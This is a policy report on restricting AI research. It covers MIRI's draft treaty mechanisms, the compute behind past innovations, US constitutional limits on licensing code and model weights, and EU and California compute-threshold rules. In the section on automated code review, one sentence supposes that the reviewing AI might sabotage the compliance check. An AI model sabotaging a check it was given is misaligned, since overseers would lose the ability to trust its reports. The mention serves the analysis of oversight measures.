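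Scher gives automated code review the highest priority in this group. An organisation would submit all its production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, to an AI system that looks for restricted research. To protect trade secrets, the system would report only relevant findings, such as a file containing a new training algorithm, and human inspectors would step in when needed. Of the four measures, this one exposes ordinary programming the most, because it covers even the code for billing and the website. If a company made 10,000 code changes a week and the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 100 harmless changes to examine every week. The system could also miss violations, since programmers might disguise their code or the reviewing AI might sabotage the check. Inspectors would also need proof that the right review takes place every time.

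Registration of research plans comes closest to a licence. Researchers would submit a plan before starting, and the authorities would screen it, possibly with automated tools to save time. If the authorities could reject plans, registration would amount to a licence. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations and to make deliberate ones harder to excuse. US regulators already review clinical trials in advance, but a trial has a named drug and a fixed procedure. Programmers often find improvements by experimenting with a slow program, without a plan they could register. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

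Under pre-publication review, researchers would submit finished results to the authorities, who would decide whether they contained restricted research. American precedents include the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of some patent applications. Review would be hard to apply to software because many programmers work in public repositories, where each change is published as soon as they upload it. High-risk projects would have to wait for clearance before publishing each correction or stop working in public.

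Instead of waiting for submissions, the authorities would place resident auditors full-time in selected organisations to watch the work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. MIRI's draft would use American and Chinese auditors who report to the treaty organisation. It suggests sending them to projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A company with a lawful project like this, such as a very large weather model, might therefore have to show its code to a foreign government's auditor. The code could also change every day, unlike a reactor. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse some of the 28 mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

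### How little compute new methods need

Compliance checks of this kind work only if the authorities know who is doing the research, and another MIRI study suggests that they often would not. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the top speed of the hardware. The examples below give that speed as an equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips.

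| Innovation | Year | Total operations in the experiments | Hardware, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among chips | 2019 | negligible | 51 |
| Tensor parallelism, which splits matrix multiplications among chips | 2019 | 7 × 10^22 | 65 |
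| Training with 8-bit numbers (FP8-LM) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | not available |

Limiting every researcher to the equivalent of 8 H100 chips would have prevented only about half of the innovations Barnett studied, as would limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

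The "half" figure for hardware rests on incomplete data. Barnett has hardware figures for 23 innovations, and 13 of those used less than 8 H100s. Another 13 innovations have no hardware figures. All but one of these date from 2022 or later, and ten took more than 10^22 operations, so the share of recent innovations feasible on a small cluster is probably lower. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, but researchers under a cap would waste less compute than these teams did. The compute behind new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But part of the growth probably reflects the larger clusters available to researchers.

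Research on this scale would be very hard to detect. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. At the price Karpathy paid for computation, all the experiments in the transformer paper would cost a little over $100. Thresholds on individual training runs would not catch this work either. Barnett estimates that 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 operations in total, the level below which MIRI's draft lets anyone train freely, and that none reached 10^24. The largest took about 1/260 of the 10^26 operations in the recent American bills. The study supports MIRI's argument that limits on training would not stop people from finding better methods, but it also shows that a ban on developing those methods would be hard to enforce.

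### Copying, publication and general-purpose libraries

Training code is much easier to copy than a trained model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, whereas Julio's *Demystifying AI* describes microgpt, a program by Karpathy that trains and runs a tiny GPT in about 200 lines of Python. A new method may change only a few lines of such a program. Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. MIRI's draft relies on inspectors to notice a new method when someone uses it in a large run on a monitored cluster, and does not try to recall code that is already public. This monitoring would deny a secret project the biggest machines, but Scher acknowledges that it cannot stop the project from using its own.

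Once anyone publishes a method, researchers everywhere can use it. The draft would ban publication of prohibited research in member countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with publications and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The classification process could itself reveal information, because telling an applicant that an idea is prohibited also confirms that it looks promising. A publication ban would also face free-speech objections in the United States.

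General-purpose libraries are harder to license. One of Barnett's 36 innovations, fully sharded data parallelism, is a feature of PyTorch, a free library used for everything from student exercises to the largest models. A licence for software with that feature would cover all of these uses. If the licence applied only to general-purpose AI, the library's developers could not know which of their users needed one. Thirteen of the 36 innovations only make the same calculations run faster or across more chips. DeepSeek-V3 uses one of these, warp specialization, a technique for organising work on graphics chips that academics published in 2014, three years before the transformer. A reviewer at the time would have had no reason to call it AI research. The draft's exemption for particular applications would protect a weather model, but not a faster routine that both weather models and language models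 could use.

### AI systems that do the research

AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories, and they can also run experiments. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Karpathy let an AI agent edit 630 lines of training code for a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Critics noted that laboratories had used automated searches for years, but those searches mostly relied on random or evolutionary changes, whereas Karpathy's agent could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier results. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to do the same, although their training code is orders of magnitude longer.

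An 11% improvement is hardly "dramatic", so Article VIII might not restrict such an experiment. But ten such improvements, if they combined fully, would cut training time by almost a factor of three, and none would be restricted individually. Registering experiments would also be awkward when an agent thinks of a new one every few minutes. Interviews with staff, another of Scher's mechanisms, would reveal little if no person had chosen the changes. According to Scher, people remain important to research at the leading companies, but AI systems will probably take over much more of it within several years.

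Barnett, who supports research restrictions, warns in *The Closing Window* that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate research. Scher, another supporter, thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Classifiers could check AI systems' inputs and outputs for signs of restricted research. But a model needs few chips to run, so governments would have to monitor almost every cluster.

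Scher also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. A treaty might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. The limit on code would directly affect ordinary programmers, because training on code helps make a model a good programming assistant. It would also not affect existing models, and researchers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. When MIRI wrote its draft, Scher and colleagues said that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially, but that assumption is much weaker at the end of 2026.

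### Testing at scale and the number of experts

When critics say that anyone could do this research in secret, proponents reply that a promising result on a small model is weak evidence that the idea will work on a large one. Scher cites reports from industry that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, an older design. According to Scher, it found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. A secret project would therefore have to test its ideas on larger clusters, which governments can find more easily.

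This reply is good where the aim is to build the world's most capable model. It is weaker against the danger MIRI uses to justify research restrictions, that better methods will eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster. That person would only need to know whether the methods work at that cluster's scale. The reply is also weaker for changes that leave the mathematics unchanged, because engineers may need many chips to test them, but only for a few training steps.

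The other reply is that few people can push the field forward. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in the published credits of six leading models and estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in all. They believe a few hundred people are critical. Governments could realistically keep in touch with a group of that size, and a country that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract notice. But the group has no clear boundary. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Academics produced seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list, including FlashAttention, so a register of company staff would have missed their inventors. AI agents that can replace some of this expertise weaken the argument further.

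These replies make research restrictions more plausible as part of a worldwide halt, in which governments monitor most large clusters and accept heavy surveillance of a few thousand people. They do not support a national licence for training code, which would burden programmers at home while researchers abroad continued to publish better methods. A national licensing law could still include the code check from Article IV. Only developers planning a run above a high compute threshold would have to apply, and they would submit their training code with the application. The law would not need MIRI's list of approved techniques, which could delay safer methods along with more powerful ones.

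The agency would then have to lower its threshold as algorithms improved. If compute requirements kept falling by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^22 after eight to nine years. MIRI estimates that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

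## US constitutional limits on licensing code and model weights

In the United States, a licence for training code would face a constitutional objection that a licence for large training runs mostly avoids, because a company that wants to run 100,000 chips for three months is asking to operate machinery. A researcher who posts a training program online is publishing text, so requiring an official's permission first would be a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and the government has to overcome that presumption.

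These limits come from US law. European courts also examine prior restraints closely, but under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights they ask whether a restriction has a clear legal basis and is proportionate to an aim such as public safety.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the US State Department classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the department whether he needed a licence to publish it. He had described Snuffle in a paper with equations, in source code (the human-readable text of a program) and in English instructions that closely followed the code. The department replied that he needed a licence for all three. It dropped this requirement for the paper only after he sued.

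President Clinton moved these licences to the Commerce Department in 1996, and Bernstein continued his suit against the new rules. The Ninth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, described those rules in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Posting encryption code online counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

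The judges ruled two to one for Bernstein, finding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Snuffle was a good example because Bernstein had written it partly to show that the export rules were absurd, and had left out a component it needed to encrypt anything. The government argued that code is different because it controls a computer. The majority replied that expression does not lose its protection just because it has some function, and that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes.

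The licence also failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion and because the rules lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), including a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court. The Ninth Circuit called its holding narrow, said that much software is surely not expressive, and expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, considered source code a building tool, since most people who want an encryption program want to encrypt messages, not to read the program.

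In September 1999 the court withdrew the Bernstein decision and ordered a rehearing, which never took place because the government changed the rules first. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, a January 2000 amendment let the Commerce Department exempt publicly available encryption source code from licensing. Later judges can find the withdrawn opinion persuasive, but it does not bind them.

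Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. They also said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but might need a licence for an electronic copy containing the same code. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court then considers what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The Sixth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its interest is important, that the harm is real and that the rule directly reduces the harm. It did not decide whether the licensing requirement passed that test, and sent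 the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed.

The export rules therefore came to depend heavily on publication. The 1999 version already exempted publicly available non-encryption software and software from fundamental research, and the 2000 amendment extended similar treatment to encryption source code. Such exemptions reduce the conflict with free speech, but they would greatly weaken controls on AI. A company that needed a licence to sell a training program privately abroad could avoid the requirement by posting the program publicly.

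### What code says and what it does

The third major case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), involved a ban rather than a licence. Eric Corley had posted source and object code for a program that decrypted DVDs, and a federal copyright law prohibited distributing such tools. According to the Third Circuit's account in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Second Circuit treated both kinds of code as speech when programmers use it to communicate with each other. It still upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny, because the law applied to the code only for its capacity to make a computer decrypt DVDs. It also held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense.

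Since then, the government has usually won when it regulated what code does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists several examples. In 2008 a district court upheld the indictment of an engineer for exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code is speech. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a challenge to the copyright law from Corley's case, reasoning that any effect on expression was incidental.

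The 2026 case involved Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol without a serial number. A 2018 New Jersey law made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company argued that all computer code is protected speech.

The Third Circuit disagreed in February. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. The Sixth Circuit had compared source code with a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison because a score, unlike code, cannot carry out a task just by being written. It also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank can teach people how to rob banks, but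 nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

A court following this decision must determine from the facts whether the material is source code or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it conveys. The judges did not apply these tests to the gun files because the company's complaint had not explained what each file did, and the company had turned down a chance to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code.

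The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October, which requires the interest of only one justice (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech (Mark and Scher, 2025), so a ruling could change the legal position of training code nationwide.

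### A paper and its source code

A paper that describes a training algorithm has the strongest protection of anything an AI licence might cover. Even the State Department eventually conceded that Bernstein could publish his paper. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI research, like the ban on publishing restricted methods in MIRI's draft treaty, as a classic prior restraint. To stop a publication on national security grounds, the government would have to prove that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. It failed to prove this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

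The government did succeed in 1979, when a district court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. No higher court reviewed the order, because a newspaper published the information and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher point out that the government could show what a hydrogen bomb does, but had no comparable evidence about AI. Immediate harm would be at least as hard to prove, because even if a paper explains how to cut training compute by a third, someone still has to apply the method, find the chips, train a dangerous model and misuse it.

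Training source code has a less secure claim to First Amendment protection, but Mark and Scher think it is probably protected. People write, discuss and refine training algorithms in Python, a language programmers can read, and universities teach similar techniques. That argument is convincing for published code. Karpathy's nanoGPT, for instance, shows other programmers how to train a language model, and it would have a strong claim under either the Sixth or the Third Circuit's approach. A company's private code for dividing a model among thousands of chips has a weaker claim if the company uses it only to operate its cluster. Mark and Scher also expect commercial algorithms to raise different concerns from Bernstein's academic work.

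A law that required a licence to publish any training code would cover both programs. That breadth makes it bad policy, and the law would probably also fail in court for the same reason. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a rule that restricts speech may not be substantially broader than its purpose requires.

### Weights and the training run

Mark and Scher reach the opposite conclusion about model weights. People do not discuss a trillion parameters one by one, and researchers mostly cannot explain how the numbers produce a model's behaviour. Weights work as instructions to a machine, so Mark and Scher compare them with object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

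Comparing model weights to object code is a weaker argument against First Amendment protection for weights than its proponents suggest, because neither Bernstein nor Corley shows that a file loses protection when people cannot easily read it. In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected, because the encryption program at issue, Snuffle, did not involve any and the parties had given the court no evidence about object code's expressive uses. In Corley, the Second Circuit presumed that object code is speech between programmers.

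The Third Circuit has since provided better support for Mark and Scher's conclusion. It compared code to an aeronautical chart, which conveys information but which pilots use much as they use a compass. Similarly, most people who download weights want to run the model, not study the numbers. But a court that looks at actual use would also have to consider exceptions. If a university team released a small model's weights with a paper so that others could check its findings, the release would be part of a scientific exchange. Weights are therefore probably unprotected in ordinary commercial release, but the question is more open than their account implies. MIRI describes the analysis as a starting point outside the supervising team's expertise on its summary page for their work, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025).

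A large training run is the easiest of the four to license, because running a program on a cluster is conduct. The Ninth Circuit distinguished Bernstein's licence from a building permit, an example it took from the Supreme Court. A city could misuse permits to punish a newspaper that wants to build a printing plant, but it would rarely have the chance, so courts wait for evidence of misuse. A licence for a run above 10^26 operations would resemble a building permit if it depended on the amount of computation and the security of the site. The developer could still publish its papers and code without permission. An agency that inspected the training code as part of an application would need to stay within the same limits, and could not hold up a run because it disliked the developer's published ideas.

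### The case for broad protection

In *AI + 1A*, Corbin Barthold (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects AI much more widely. One of the two doctrines he relies on is the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It had earlier ruled for a bookseller because rules that made him stock fewer books would also limit what the public could read. Barthold reasons that restrictions on AI companies would likewise limit what their users can learn.

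The other doctrine is editorial control. A developer decides what data to train on, what objectives to set and what the model should refuse to say, much as a newspaper editor decides what to print. Barthold rejects Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that protection may depend on a human expressive choice behind the output. Courts have not resolved the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a district judge refused to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled.

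Barthold's argument mainly concerns model outputs, so it is weaker against a licence for training runs. Such a licence does not forbid any particular statement, and an applicant who is refused can still train a smaller model on the same data. Some burdens on an AI company, such as needing a building permit for a data centre, do not restrict its users' right to information. But the editorial argument would matter if an agency refused a licence because of the political slant of the training data or of the answers it expected from the model.

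Whether a rule regulates content matters more for a licence to release a model, because the agency would probably test the model by reading its answers. Mark and Scher accept that a court could treat a test for bioweapon instructions as regulation of content. Strict scrutiny would then require the government to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think the government could succeed, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher consider biological weapons a closer match to that case than the risk of people losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

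If releasing a model counts as speech, the licensing law should include clear grounds for refusal, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The encryption rules lacked the first three. A purely content-neutral rule on the time, place or manner of speech might not need all these procedures, but drafting a law on that assumption would be risky. Replacing the licence with a duty to disclose information would avoid the prior restraint but could raise a separate First Amendment issue, since the Constitution also limits the government's power to compel speech.

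### Vague phrases and numerical lines

A licensing law must also satisfy due process. A law is void for vagueness if an ordinary person cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that it invites seriously discriminatory enforcement. The Third Circuit applied this test to New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed objected that a file may be useful to one programmer but not another. The judges upheld the wording because it covered a narrow class of files with a specific function. They reasoned that a law is vague if it is unclear which fact the prosecution must prove, but that difficulty in proving the fact is a matter for the trial.

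The distinction favours a numerical threshold. If a law requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations, the prosecution must prove that a run exceeded that number. Experts may disagree about the count, but they would know what to count. A developer can also estimate the number before training, so it would know whether to apply for a licence.

If the law required a licence for "advanced AI research", a student, a chip designer and a prosecutor could each interpret the term differently, and no fact would settle which of them was right. Congress could reduce the problem by listing particular activities, since courts do not require perfect clarity. The wording in MIRI's draft treaty, which refers to research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, would be harder to fix because applying it requires predicting what later researchers will do.

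A compute threshold determines only who has to apply for a licence. The law also needs clear grounds for refusing one, especially if it restricts speech. The Ninth Circuit said that the national-interest standard in Bernstein's case was "little better than no constraint at all". A licensing law with an exact compute threshold would have the same defect if it let officials refuse any application on national-interest grounds.

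### Authority from Congress

Even a well-drafted licence would fail if the agency had no legal power to issue it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a major question, and conclude that no existing agency has the power to license AI.

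Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think the Act might support compulsory reports on large training runs, but probably not restrictions on releasing weights or publishing research. Congress would need to grant those powers explicitly. A licensing agency would then have to justify its criteria with evidence and, unless an exception applied, invite public comment before adopting them. Revisions would generally face the same requirements, which would make it hard to keep a compute threshold current as algorithms improve.

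## Counting the compute in a training run

A threshold on training runs relies on the developer's own estimate of how much compute a run uses. The law therefore has to specify which operations count toward the total, and regulators need a way to check the estimate.

### Lines at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26

The US threshold dates from 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and Illinois now all use 10^26. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, traces the high thresholds in state bills to the order.

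The EU has two lower thresholds. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission added a threshold of 10^23 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives developers no simple test.

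| Rule | Line, in operations | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose model, so the provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | In use, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
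| California, S.B. 53 | 10^26 | Developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks | Signed September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | 10^26 | Similar, plus compulsory third-party evaluation | Approved 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked 2025 |

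The Commission based the lower EU threshold of 10^23 operations on eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. One of the eight had 3.8 billion parameters and stayed below 10^23, while another had only 600 million and exceeded it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

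The 10^23 figure is also only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training compute exceeds the figure. A small developer cannot rely entirely on the compute count, because a model below the figure is, in exceptional cases, general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

Neither EU number appears to have changed in 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art (text at ai-act-law.eu). France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary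 legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, describes the Act's 2026 amendments as a response to implementation problems such as missing technical standards and slow progress on national governance.

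### From plan to notification

The Commission advises providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, since by then they have planned the run and reserved the hardware. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total during the run and for as long as it continues to develop the model.

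In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer can know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross the compute threshold. They also recommend a first notice once the developer has settled how much compute the run will get, which they place three to four weeks before training. Both estimates are inferred from limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, but on either one the developer knows before the run starts.

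A developer that knew three weeks before training that its run would cross the threshold, and took the full two weeks allowed for notice, would notify the Commission a week before training. One that knew only a week ahead could notify it a week after training started. Neither has to wait for an answer. A licensing agency would need to see plans much earlier, when the compute estimates are rougher, because three or four weeks is a short time to decide an application. It would also have little to examine before training, so Erben and colleagues propose that developers file a second notice when training ends and a third when the model is final.

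When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. For instance, it could submit forecast benchmark scores to show that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot cite its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

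Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request.

California's definition also applies before a training run reaches the compute threshold. The statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer on the first day, even though the run will not pass 10^26 until it is half finished.

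### What belongs in the total

For the 10^23 indicator, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses a cumulative total that generally includes all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. California's statute counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at a task) or other material modification.

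| Computation | EU, for the 10^25 line | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
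| Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Training after pre-training used to be small enough to ignore, but that is changing. Erben and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developer used about 20% of its compute budget after pre-training. If another company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and divided its budget the same way, its total would be about 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold only because of the later training.

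Updates after release can have the same effect in the EU. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model. If a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^23 each month to improve it, the total passes 10^25 in the third month. The Act's wording is less clear, since recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment".

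Synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model, can change the total even more. Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens come from the company's private trillion-parameter model, which performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it generates. If the company keeps every token it generates, the synthetic data add 2 × 10^24 operations and the total stays below 10^25. If it keeps only the best tenth, it has to generate 10 trillion tokens, and the total rises to 2.6 × 10^25.

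Read literally, the guidelines would then allow the company to publish the synthetic data and return to a count of 6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public material, but that reason hardly applies to the company that made the data. The larger model's training, about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the earlier example, would never count toward the smaller model's total.

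The EU total mostly excludes failed runs. The Commission doesn't count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research or abandoned experiments with synthetic data. A company could use more compute on such experiments than on the final run without changing the figure it reports. Neither text specifically addresses a run that crashes and resumes from an earlier save. The lost work did not shape the finished weights, so it probably doesn't count toward the total, though it still appears in the record of chip hours.

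California does not specify how to count operations, which matters most when a program repeats calculations to save memory. Large runs often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The Commission excludes the extra 2, but a literal count of the "integer or floating-point operations" in California's definition would include them. Such a run that measures 8 × 10^25 by the Commission's method would measure 1.07 × 10^26 by the literal count.

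### When another company modifies the model

Many businesses adapt existing models instead of training their own. The Commission counts such a business as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification would have to take more than 2 × 10^25.

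The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of operations would have allowed far more retraining of small models than of large ones. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present.

A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. In the example, a company that knew the original figure could use six times as much compute before becoming a provider as one that did not.

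Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model beyond the limit has to document only their changes and the new data. Anyone who does the same to a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of duties, including notification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third test as the specific condition for becoming a provider, whereas the guidelines treat it as indicative. The difference matters for modifications with serious effects, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, because they may take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The general rule about systemic risk could cover such a modification, but the one-third test would not.

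California's wording leads to a different, less certain result. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25. The statute's count includes the original run and any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and the second company used only 10^25. The better reading may be that the model is covered but does not make either company a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would fall well short of the one-third threshold.

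### Chips, time and utilisation

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. One is the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. The other works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × top speed of each chip × utilisation

Training on 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 6.2 × 10^25 operations if each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of NVIDIA's H100. The calculation is 20,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4. The total is about six times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26. The run passes the EU threshold on the fifteenth day and would need 145 days at the same pace to reach the American one.

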